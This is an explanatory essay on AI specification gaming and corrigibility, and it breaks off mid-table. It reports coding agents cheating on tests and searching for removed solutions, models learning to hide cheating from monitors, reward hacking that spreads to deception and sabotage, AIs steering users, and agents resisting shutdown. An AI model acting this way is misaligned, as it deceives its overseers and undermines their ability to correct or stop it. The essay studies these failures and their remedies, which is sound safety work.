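Unlike METR's requests, Zhong and colleagues' strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain the fault if the tests were wrong. The looser versions only told it to write the function and leave the tests alone, and the loosest also asked it to pass all the tests, which made the instructions impossible to obey in full. Some of the original 92 per cent may therefore be due to a confusing request. The success of the option to stop suggests that GPT-5 and o3 often cheated when they had no acceptable way to give up. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

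Asking for honesty also works better when the person asking knows what to forbid. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, three of which involved coding. In one of the others, a model recording sales could meet its quota by logging an invalid sale. Instructions that named the exact exploit reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely cheated. Cheating fell close to zero in the sales setting, but the effect was smaller in the coding problems. The researchers point out that real users would seldom know every possible exploit, so they could not write such precise instructions. Banning floods one at a time had the same problem.

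Developers can improve the tests without the agent's cooperation. Thaman randomised intermediate results, protected the files used for scoring, added checks at each step and removed access to files the agent did not need. The average success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so the models had not needed the cheats to do well. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks, but some cheating remained.

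### Does blocking one exploit lead to another?

When a loophole was closed in *ImpossibleBench*, cheating moved elsewhere less than the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy would suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 had cheated mainly by editing tests, and making the tests read-only was particularly effective against it, although other ways to cheat remained. Thaman's figures for cheating also fell by almost nine tenths when he closed several loopholes together. A maximiser would have switched to the best remaining exploit, so these agents seem to have had preferred exploits that they often didn't replace when they were blocked.

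Gui found more persistence on harder tasks. He chose 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs, ran each model three times on each repair, removed every copy of the solution and cut off network access. Nearly every model looked for the solution anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and some widened the search when they found nothing in the first places they looked. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this, so his results don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

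Training a model not to cheat can instead teach it to hide its cheating. A developer might use a second model to look for cheating and penalise whatever it finds, but METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the second model misses. According to Rogero, models that OpenAI trained this way sometimes learned to conceal their reasoning while they continued to cheat. METR prefers to use detection to find the loophole and then close it, so that training never rewards an undetected cheat. It also considers it useful that current models cheat openly, because developers can see the problem and act on it.

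### Training that spreads the habit

Reinforcement learning appears to make cheating more common. Thaman compared two models with the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, later trained mainly to imitate examples, cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, later trained with reinforcement learning instead, cheated in 13.9 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning and found relative increases in cheating of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was about 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and 301 per cent in the coding ones.

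Neither comparison fully isolates the cause. Thaman's two models differ in all of their later training, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. Part of the rise may therefore come from greater ability. Still, both results are what we would expect if training had rewarded cheats that developers failed to catch.

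Learning to cheat on tests may affect a model's other behaviour too. In 2025, Anthropic studied models that learned to exploit their tests during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Rogero's summary, these models became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Thaman describes similar effects, but only in some of Anthropic's evaluations. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed it.

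The most successful remedy in that work, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the tests. A model that then exploits a test is following its instructions, so the training does not teach it to defy them. If that explanation is right, the wider damage came less from the exploit than from learning to do something forbidden. Rogero cautions that nobody understands very well why the method works, and that other researchers have found gaps in it.

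In Anthropic's experiment, the faulty score changed how the model behaved where there were no tests to pass. Yudkowsky's cases include nothing quite like this. The AI in his smile example keeps the same goal throughout. A designer who asks only what would score highest on the stated goal would not have predicted the change in Anthropic's model.

### Habits and maximisers

None of these agents has a written utility function that it consults before acting. METR points out that its evaluations do not reward the model for a high score. It argues that a model cheats in them because cheating earned rewards in training and the evaluations look similar. Gui likewise calls the search for absent solutions a learned shortcut. His results fit that description, though an agent that was unsure whether a solution was available might also look for one, since looking takes very little effort.

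Claude Opus 4.7 had the same opportunities to cheat in *SWE-Marathon* as GPT-5.5 and used them about one fiftieth as often. Developers can evidently train capable agents that usually leave an available exploit alone, whereas a maximiser of test scores would use the exploit whenever it gave a higher score. That is encouraging for designers, but it makes coding agents an imperfect stand-in for the AIs in Yudkowsky's argument. Their cheating is good evidence that designers overlook options and that an agent can know what someone wants and still do something else. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system that really did search for the highest score would choose an extreme option.

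It is also unclear whether agents cheat more often as they improve. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies disagree about how often they cheat. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more often, except among the GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found a similar trend, except among the Claude models, and a third study found less cheating among more capable models.

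Most of the tasks so far have been bounded jobs inside a sealed computer, where cheating does little harm beyond spoiling a score. In 2025 METR called the behaviour it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", partly because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. The stakes have since risen. Rogero recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests.

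## An AI told to paint all cars pink

Yudkowsky's main test for an AI much more capable than these coding agents is also a bounded job, though a large one. Somebody tells a genie to paint all the cars on Earth pink. He describes a safe genie as one that people could trust with this order, and he stresses that it should *just* paint the cars.

The order to paint all cars pink is a useful example because hardly anything in it is a matter of opinion. An AI told to make people happy needs some account of happiness, which philosophers still argue about, but nobody needs a theory of the good to tell a pink car from a blue one. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* makes the same point about an order for a strawberry. People know well enough what "strawberry" means, as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them, and a designer can explain it without settling the rest of human value.

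Yudkowsky lists several ways the order could still go wrong.

| What the AI does | Why that scores well |
|---|---|
| Fills space with tiny pink cars | The score rises with every pink car, and small ones use less material |
| Paints everything in the world pink | Almost anything might turn out to count as a car |
| Paints the cars white and shines pink light on them | White paint is cheaper, and the cars look pink |
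| Uses poisonous paint | It is cheaper too |
| Releases self-copying machines that go on copying themselves after the last car | The goal contains no reason to stop them |

Capping the score would prevent the tiny cars, but as with the cauldron, the AI could still go to extremes to be certain of success. Suppose the AI scores 1 if every car is pink and 0 otherwise, and the world contains 1,000 doubtful objects, such as golf buggies and rusted wrecks, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of counting as a car. If the AI paints none of them, the probability that it has missed no cars is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Painting all 1,000 raises that to 100 per cent. For the same reason, the AI would also paint a million objects that were even less likely to count as cars.

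The poisonous paint is a different sort of failure, because an AI could understand "car" and "pink" perfectly and still use it. To reject the paint, the AI has to give some weight to people's health, which the order did not mention. The same is true of avoiding a pedestrian who is standing between the sprayer and the car. Even a trivial order therefore raises the problem of value identification, because the task is easy to describe but the list of things the AI must not do while carrying it out could be as long as Frankena's list of values.

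Researchers have therefore tried to split the problem into parts that need less knowledge of human values. The AI has to aim at cars rather than pictures of cars, notice when its examples are ambiguous, prefer ordinary ways of doing the job, leave the rest of the world roughly as it was, and ask its user about anything doubtful. It should also stop safely when told to, even halfway through, which is the difficulty in Yudkowsky's next case.

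### Pointing at a car through a webcam

Suppose the designer holds a photograph of a pink car in front of the AI's webcam and tells it to "do this". The AI receives only a grid of pixels. It might conclude that its goal is to see more pink pixels, to make the designer show it more photographs, or to make people take pictures of cars.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, distinguishes a goal about sensory data from a goal about the things that cause the data. An AI with the first kind of goal can succeed by putting a picture in front of its own camera, while the second kind requires it to change something in the world. People almost never want only for a machine to see certain pixels, so the designer needs to teach the AI the second kind of goal, but has only sensory data to teach it with.

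In a comment under Yudkowsky's list of problems, Paul Christiano described a real case he had heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it looked to its cameras as if it were in the slot, although it was far away. Christiano thought the group then fixed the problem by giving the recogniser the positions of the robot's joints. This is a second-hand account of one experiment, and Christiano says it does not show the full difficulty, but it does show that a weak robot can make a task look done when it isn't, without any plan to deceive.

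Adding people to the arrangement does not close that gap. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of the camera, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The chain of causes runs from the farm to the strawberry, to the second person's eyes, judgement and finger, and finally to the button. The designer wants the AI to learn the concept near the start of the chain, but the labels come from the button press at the end.

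An accurate learner will tend to prefer the end as well. Suppose the second person labelled 1,000 objects and made three mistakes, one of them when she slipped on a banana peel and pressed the button for a scarf. The concept "strawberry" fits 997 of the labels, while "whatever makes her press the button" fits all 1,000 because it also covers her mistakes. An AI that has learned the second concept can succeed with a convincing plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

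This problem can stay hidden until late. An AI that understands fruit but not people can't use a concept that involves the second person's psychology, so it learns about strawberries, as intended. Once it understands her well enough, it can use that concept, which predicts the labels better. A designer could forbid concepts that depend on the second person. Arbital warns that the AI might then learn a set of strawberry properties so elaborate that it amounts to a model of how she reacts to the strawberry, which would be another case of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital does not regard the problem as hopeless and suggests some defences, such as limiting how complicated the strawberry concept may become after the AI has learned it adequately.

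Taylor and colleagues doubt that designers can keep ahead by adding sensors, as the robot's makers did, because a more capable AI could fool more sensors. They propose a goal that depends on what the AI expects to observe later. A person puts a real sandwich in a room while the AI watches, and the AI notes the resulting state of the world, G. A function φ summarises any state s as a short list of numbers from which the AI can predict its future observations well. The utility function is then

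U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖²,

which is highest when the summary of s matches the summary of G. A printed photograph of a sandwich may give the camera the same picture as a real one, but the AI would expect a different picture if the camera moved. The two states should therefore have different summaries, and the photograph should score badly.

An AI could still connect its inputs to a virtual room where the sandwich looks real from every side. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change only slowly, which they present as a line of research that still needs formal work. Just before the AI plugs itself in, it could look around and find no sandwich, so its summary is far from φ(G). If the summary can't jump, it is still far from φ(G) just afterwards, but it might drift towards φ(G) during a long stay.

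### When the examples fit more than one concept

A learner can also aim at the wrong thing because its examples do not separate two concepts. The usual illustration is a neural network that the US army supposedly trained to recognise tanks. It did very well, but somebody then noticed that the photographs of one kind of tank came from sunny days and those of the other from cloudy days, so the network had learned to judge brightness. Taylor and colleagues call the story a parable, but they add a similar one that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about his own laboratory. A program there learned to identify insects on microscope slides by the size of the air bubbles, which depended on the day someone prepared the slide.

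Brightness is the simpler concept, so a learner that always picks the simplest explanation will pick it. The designer wants a learner that detects that both concepts fit and checks with a person which one is right. A 2008 method of this kind, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. If they all agree about a new case, it gives their answer. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know" and refers the case to a person.

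Suppose a learner has two hypotheses, that a car counts as pink if its paint is pink and that it counts as pink if it looks pink. Both fit photographs taken in daylight, but they disagree about a white car under a pink lamp. The learner therefore asks about that car, and the answer rules out one hypothesis. In the simplest setting, where the learner has a finite list of definite hypotheses that includes the right one, every question removes at least one wrong hypothesis. With a list of 1,000, the learner asks at most 999 questions and never answers wrongly.

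That is an unusually strong guarantee, and it would prevent the white-paint trick if it applied. But Taylor and colleagues note that efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is right. An AI that knows enough to repaint the world's cars would need a far richer set. Many other methods assume that future cases will resemble past ones, an assumption that fails when the AI's own actions create the new cases. For example, the army's opponents might start disguising their tanks once they learned about the classifier.

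The way the AI asks also affects the answer. If it makes a plastic strawberry to test whether that counts, the strawberry fools the person into pressing the button, and the AI gets a yes. If it presses the button itself to test whether that counts, it gets another yes. Arbital concludes that a capable AI would have to describe the competing concepts to its user in advance, because an experiment interferes with the signal the AI relies on for its answer.

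### Burritos and conservative concepts

An AI could avoid some of these questions by staying close to the examples it has. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a guessing game. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, 4, 14 and 28 do not, and several rules fit these examples.

| Rule | How many numbers from 1 to 100 it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
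| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is the simplest, but it also accepts numbers like 9^999, which are nothing like the examples. The last accepts nothing new, so an AI that used it could never make another instance. A conservative concept lies between them. It is simple and accepts as few further cases as possible. One reader, Emma Borhanian, asked whether the list of four numbers was really more complicated than the rule about primes, since the learner first needs the idea of a prime number. She was right that seven examples are too few to decide this, and the answer depends on which ideas the learner already has.

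Arbital applies the idea to an AI that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates them probably does not mention poison. The designer could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still use ricin, and after an example with ricin it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative rule needs none of these examples, because the good burritos all happen to be free of poison.

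Under a simple version of such a rule, the AI would measure several properties of the five burritos and accept a new one only if each property fell within the range already seen. None of the five contains botulinum toxin, so the permitted amount is zero. The rule excludes the toxin even though nobody thought of it, provided that the AI measures the toxin or something that varies with it.

However, a narrow rule also rejects good burritos. If a property varies continuously among burritos, a sixth burrito has a two in three chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first five. With 20 independent properties, the chance that it falls within the range on all 20 is (2/3)^20, or about one in 3,300. With 1,000 examples instead of five, about 96 per cent of ordinary burritos would pass. Conservatism works best where people can supply many examples of what they want, as they can for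 burritos and painted cars but not for a cure that nobody has found.

In the discussion under the page, a reader suggested that a conservative concept was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. The penalty would help only with mistakes that appear in the training data. If the data contain no poisoned burritos, a rule that ignores poison makes no false positives there, so increasing the penalty has no effect on it.

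Arbital also recommends that the AI's plans be conservative. Such an AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling a burrito with nanomachines, and it would paint cars roughly the way people do. If it found that an unusual step was much better, it could flag the step for the user. This would catch the plan to take stars apart for more cars and paint, even if every other safeguard had missed it.

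Ordinary things produced by ordinary means can still be terrible, as Arbital's example shows. An AI that conservatively pursued smiles would produce them only on real human heads that felt pleasure, which rules out the molecular smileys. It might then give everybody heroin, an existing drug with a known effect. The AI is also still maximising within the permitted set, and it may find the one dangerous item there. Christiano objected instead that a conservative AI would be at a significant disadvantage to one with no such limits. That matters if other people are building unrestricted AIs.

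### Penalising large effects

Low impact is the approach that researchers have worked out in most detail. Arbital's *Low impact* starts from the hope that "big effect" is a much simpler idea than "bad effect". Deciding which effects are bad requires knowing a lot about what people value. An AI that avoided all large effects its task didn't need would avoid the large bad ones without having to recognise them. A list of forbidden effects also goes out of date when the AI gains new abilities, while a general preference for small effects might not.

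Most proposals have the same general form. The AI chooses the plan π with the highest value of

T(π) − λ × E[d(o_π, o_0)].

Here T(π) is how well the plan does the task, o_π is the plan's outcome, and o_0 is a baseline, often what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The function d measures the distance between the two outcomes, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. If λ is too small, the penalty makes no difference, and if λ is too large, the AI does nothing.

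The result depends on d. Suppose painting the cars is worth 100, λ is 1, and d includes all the ways people react when they find their cars pink.

| Plan | Task | Distance from doing nothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release self-copying painting machines | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Paint the cars with ordinary paint | 100 | 10 for the paint, 30 for people's reactions | 60 |
| Paint the cars and stop people noticing | 100 | 10 for the paint, 5 for tampering with people | 85 |
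| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty eliminates the machines, as intended, but the AI's best plan is now to interfere with people's eyes or memories. No value of λ makes ordinary painting the best plan, because hiding the paint does the task equally well at a smaller distance. Taylor and colleagues give a gentler example in which an AI builds a house for someone and then keeps him out of it, because living there would change his life.

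Two other plans do well on a naive impact measure. An AI that cures cancer lowers the number of deaths each year, so it could kill people to bring that number back to the baseline. Or it could spread across the galaxy to keep everything as close as possible to where it would have been if the AI had never acted. All of these plans are edge instantiations of the impact measure rather than the original goal.

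A measure can also fail by treating every plan alike. The weather is chaotic, so any movement of a paint sprayer will eventually change where the storms go. If d adds up the movements of atoms, the AI might find that all its plans disturb the atmosphere about as much as possible, so causing a hurricane on purpose adds almost nothing to the penalty. An AI with a cruder model of the world would not have noticed this, and would have behaved well in tests. Counting only the effects the AI can foresee would help with the hurricane, but a question raised on Arbital is whether it would then be acceptable to release a poison without knowing who would be hurt.

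Somebody made the opposite error on a whiteboard, writing a proposed penalty as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. Yudkowsky, who was there, waved his hands at it speechlessly. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on slightly reducing tiny probabilities of an enormous penalty.

The designer might try to exempt whatever follows from the finished task. There would then be no penalty for people noticing their pink cars, but there would also be none for machines in the paint that went on copying themselves. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the causal structure of the AI's model, because effects caused by the goal's achievement are usually intended. They concede that this isn't always so, since a badly built house may later collapse, and that some acceptable effects, such as buying the bricks, aren't caused by the finished house. Another proposal,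 discussed on Arbital, is to allow the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. This would allow the owner to notice the painted car, which happens in nearly every case, but would rule out a plague of machines, which few ways of painting would cause. However, it could also allow an AI shutting down a nuclear power station to release the typical amount of radiation, when people would want it to release less.

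People want the AI to distinguish acceptable effects from bad ones, but that requires the knowledge of human values that limiting its impact was supposed to make unnecessary. For a single task, though, the list of acceptable effects might be short enough to write down, and writing it would still be much easier than describing everything people care about.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

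Later researchers made the measure more precise by asking what the AI could still do after acting. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind discussed two such measures in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. Under the first, relative reachability, the distance between the actual state s and a baseline state b is

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the AI could get from s to x. If eight of ten states are reachable from the baseline, and the AI's actions have made two of those eight permanently unreachable, the distance is 0.2. Painting a car pink adds little to the distance, because somebody can paint it blue again. Crushing the car adds more, and poisoning its owner makes every state in which he is alive unreachable.

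In 2018 experiments, Krakovna and her colleagues compared three baselines in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a customer while the agent walked to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt because a customer eating it would have changed that state, a very small version of the plan to freeze everything. In another world, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt, undoing the task's good effect.

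The third baseline avoided both failures. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as an impact. The same rule would remove the AI's reason to undo a cure for cancer. But an agent with this baseline has less reason to clean up after itself. If it has left a tin of poisonous paint open, doing nothing lets the fumes spread, so closing the tin counts as an impact.

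Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner developed, uses goals where relative reachability uses states. As *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* explains, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well the agent could achieve them. In simplified form, the reward for action a in state s becomes

r(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

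where Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and n is the number of auxiliary goals. The designer does not have to know the right goal. The hope is that it has enough in common with the auxiliary ones that an agent which preserves its ability to achieve them will also preserve what people care about.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to deliver parcels, grow tomatoes and sort books, and that after doing nothing the agent could score 10 on each. After spraying a car in the ordinary way, it could score 9.9, 10 and 9.8, an average change of 0.1. After releasing self-copying machines, it could score 50 on parcels and 40 on books, but 0 on tomatoes because the machines have covered the fields, an average change of about 27. Gains account for 70 of the 80 points of total change. Relative reachability would not penalise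 these gains, since it counts only losses. This makes attainable utility preservation better suited to an AI that might gather power before it does any damage.

Turner and two colleagues tested the method in 2020 in SafeLife, a set of puzzles in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and a careless agent easily destroys patterns unrelated to its task. They used only one auxiliary goal, generated at random. The agent completed its task and avoided many of the side effects, though it performed somewhat worse. That is a surprisingly good result for a random goal, and it supports the hope that "big effect" is simpler than "bad effect". Krakovna's second measure, also from 2020, rewards an agent for remaining able to do tasks that it might receive later, counting only those it could have done if it had done nothing beforehand.

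None of these worlds contained a person the agent could deceive, so we can learn little from the tests about the plan to stop people noticing. An AI that clouded its user's eyesight might lose almost none of its own abilities. Arbital also describes a problem that Stuart Armstrong found with baselines of inaction. If a second AI, which the first might have built itself, stands ready to take over the job, the first calculates that the cars will end up pink whatever it does, and that its own impact is close to zero. The second AI reasons in the same way, so together they can do anything without either counting a large impact as its own.

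### Asking before acting

An impact measure too crude to control an AI might still help it choose what to ask its operators. Arbital suggests that the AI list the large effects it expects, largest first, and let its operators decide which to allow. They would accept that people will notice the paint, but refuse the self-copying machines. The measure then only has to ensure that the list includes everything important, which is a much easier requirement.

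The list still has to be short enough to read. In an exchange preserved in the LessWrong copy of the page *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines ten people who can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the AI ranks the catastrophic step 1,000th among the things that might be wrong, nobody checks it that day. He expected any procedure strong enough to catch the disasters to also raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI wouldn't know enough to tell them apart.

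By asking questions, the AI also gains some influence over the answers. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an instruction-following AI will by default expect to succeed more often when its instructions are easier, which gives it a reason to steer its user towards easy ones. It could do this without saying anything false, for example by asking whether the user really meant to include vintage cars and mentioning how fragile they are.

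Present-day agents can have a more ordinary version of this problem. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical assistant whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late for a refund. The assistant could have prevented this by asking before it bought the ticket. But an assistant that asked before every small purchase would be useless, so it has to judge which steps are doubtful enough to ask about. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) list this among several difficulties in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. The user also has to convey what the agent should achieve and which preferences it should respect, while the agent has to choose how much detail to give and help the user check what it did.

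In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents ask questions when they should. They removed details from descriptions of software faults and gave the agents a simulated user who knew the missing facts. Agents that questioned this user did much better than agents that had to guess. But the models were poor at telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, so they often failed to identify when they needed to ask. One would expect this weakness from the tank story, since a learner that has settled on one reading doesn't consider the others.

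Giving an agent an explicit way to consult someone can help, as the option to stop and call for a person did in *ImpossibleBench*. But an order to paint all cars pink lacks the open contradictions that could prompt an agent to stop in those tasks.

### Learning what the user would approve

Christiano wanted AIs to learn to handle most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list, and in his comments on Arbital he applied this approach to the cars. He described an AI that treats "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps its user would approve. The user wants the cars painted but would object to poison, to machines that never stop and to tampering with anyone's memory. An AI that predicted those objections would need no separate rules for low impact or conservatism. He pointed out that learned systems had a much better record than systems with hand-written rules.

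He supported this with an argument about impact. Suppose an AI can't learn which changes people consider important, because that depends on too many human values, but it can learn which changes are big. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it can at least give any big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. If the changes are independent, a plan with 200 big changes has only about a 13 per cent chance of including no important ones, so the AI should ask before going ahead. An AI that learns to predict objections should therefore do at least as well as one whose designer gave it a measure of impact.

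The argument is sound if the AI predicts as well on the plans it will actually consider as on those it learned from. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. An AI might learn a peculiar substitute for "big change" that matches people's answers about simple plans but fails on cleverer ones, much as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier. Christiano acknowledged that the main change to worry about was the move from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans. Yudkowsky thought designers would have better grounds for confidence if they understood what low impact consisted of than if they had only watched a trained AI behave well. He also feared that nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment before the result mattered, because success in simple tests might not carry over. He did not object to trying both approaches at once.

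Finn's robot fits either view. It had learned to recognise success from examples, as Christiano would recommend, and when it found a way to register success without achieving it, its makers saw the misplaced block and added a measurement. If mistakes of this kind generally appear early and do no more harm than misplacing a block, learning from people's judgements, with corrections along the way, looks like a sensible way to build a genie. But the correction worked because the robot couldn't also falsify the readings from its joint sensors, and because the people watching could see where the block was.

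## An AI told to pause on request

The people who corrected Finn's robot could watch it, change it and switch it off. A genie that paints the world's cars should let its users do the same, and Yudkowsky includes a working abort button in what the order requires. A programmer can easily make a simple program obey a button, but this becomes harder when the AI can predict what would happen after a press and has a goal that it would then achieve less well.

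Such an AI could resist being switched off without fearing death. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, repeat Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If an AI's only goal is to bring coffee, and somebody might switch it off before it does, the coffee is more likely to arrive if nobody can reach the switch.

### What counts as stopping

An AI can obey "pause" literally and leave the dangerous part running. In Yudkowsky's example, the genie is building nanomachines to paint the cars when somebody presses the abort button. If only the AI stops, the nanomachines carry on, so the order also has to reach them and the copies they have made of themselves.

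A pause signal that reaches nearly all the machines may not be enough. Suppose their number doubles every hour, as with the machines that flooded the workshop, and one in a thousand misses the signal. About ten hours later, as many are running as before. A designer could instead build machines that stop unless they keep receiving permission to continue, so that any machine that lost the signal would stop.

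But stopping at once can also be dangerous. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that is putting up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Letting go of its heavy machinery immediately may endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started would require parts of it to stay active for hours or days. An AI that has to dispose of dangerous materials before it stops has in effect received a new task, which it could also carry to an extreme.

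Yudkowsky's answer is the abortable plan, which the AI could at any time convert fairly quickly into a plan with low impact. Let d measure how far an outcome is from the baseline o₀, as in the low-impact proposals. A plan π is then abortable if, for every time t, there is a short ending α such that

d(outcome of following π until t and then α, o₀) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest impact the designer will accept. This restricts the AI from the start, because it may not release machines that it could not recall. The definition is only as good as the measure d, with all the faults that low-impact measures have. It also excludes some plans that people would want. A surgeon who has opened a patient's chest has no quick way back to a low impact, and the safest ending is usually to finish the operation.

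The designer must also describe the state in which the AI should end up. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks for a utility function whose best attainable outcome is that the AI suspends itself safely to disk. The function has to rule out an AI that first builds a hidden copy of itself to carry on with the old goal, and one that takes over all the matter in the universe to make certain the original stays off. The second case is the same pursuit of certainty as in the cauldron example.

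It also matters whose requests count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The philosopher David Thorstad allows for such cases in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). His definition of the problem replaces the button with any request to shut down, and requires obedience only in specified circumstances. Somebody then has to specify those circumstances, and if the AI decides for itself which requests are valid, it can dismiss the ones that interfere with its goal.

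### The Regret Button

Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows what is wrong with trying to make an AI respect a button by giving it a very low score whenever somebody presses it. In the story, a mindless device called the Outcome Pump resets time until a chosen outcome occurs, and it can favour some futures over others according to a score. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, has a mother trapped in a burning building. He sets the score to rise with her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

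The pump has an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Every future in which the owner presses it gets a huge negative score, so the pump should be very unlikely to do anything that upsets him enough to press it. He can't remember ever pressing it, and as he reaches for it now, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

The button's designer wanted few presses because satisfied owners don't press it. But there are two ways for a press not to happen:

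P(no press) = P(the owner does not want to press) + P(the owner wants to press but cannot).

The score depends only on the sum, and a falling beam raises the second term. The owner's clean record with the pump was also poor evidence that it was safe, since a pump that prevented him from complaining would have given him much the same record as one that had always satisfied him.

### Five requirements

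Soares and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky and Armstrong, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It should let them alter it or turn it off, and it should not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, it should repair it or at least tell them. They then studied the special case of a shutdown button, and set five requirements for the agent's utility function U:

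1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives no reason for the agent to press the button itself or to cause somebody else to.
4. It gives a reason to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal, U_N.

The Regret Button violates the second. The third is less obvious, but an agent that wants to be shut down and can't reach the button might do something alarming to get people to press it. The fourth would cover the nanomachines.

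Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to meet these requirements by adding penalties for deception, for blocking the button and so on. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would search for ways to influence them that fall outside the definition of deception, which is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. They argue that nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is bound to fail. They wanted an agent with nothing to gain from resisting.

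### Making shutdown worth as much as running

Suppose an agent expects a score of 100 if it keeps running and 5 if it shuts down, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, its expected score is 99, so it disables the button. Raising the score for shutting down to 200 creates the opposite problem, because the agent then does best by pressing the button itself.

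A score of exactly 100 for shutting down would remove both incentives, but only until circumstances change. If the agent finds a better way to do its job, continuing to run might become worth 150, and it would again have a reason to resist shutdown. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, uses a correction that changes with the agent's prospects. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to keep the switch but doesn't want to cause or prevent its use.

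In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent first takes an action a and then sees whether anybody has pressed the button. Its utility is

U = U_N, if nobody has pressed it,

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody has.

U_S is a utility function that rewards a proper shutdown, which they assume the programmers already have, though they call this assumption unrealistic. The correction f(a) is the difference between what the agent expects in the two cases:

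f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

If we add this to the expected value of U_S after a press, the second term cancels:

E[U | pressed, a] = E[U_S | pressed, a] + f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a].

The two cases are now worth the same, so the probability of a press no longer affects the agent's expected utility. With the numbers above, the correction is 95, and shutting down is worth 5 + 95 = 100. Leaving the button alone is worth 100 however likely a press is, while disabling it is worth 99. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can't change the correction, so it does best by maximising U_S and shutting down.

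This solution is elegant for an agent with nothing else to decide. But suppose the agent is writing the software for its building machinery, and including a stop command would lower its score by 1. Without the command, a shutdown would leave the machines running unattended, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S.

| Software | Value if running | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Shutdown after correction |
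|---|---|---|---|---|
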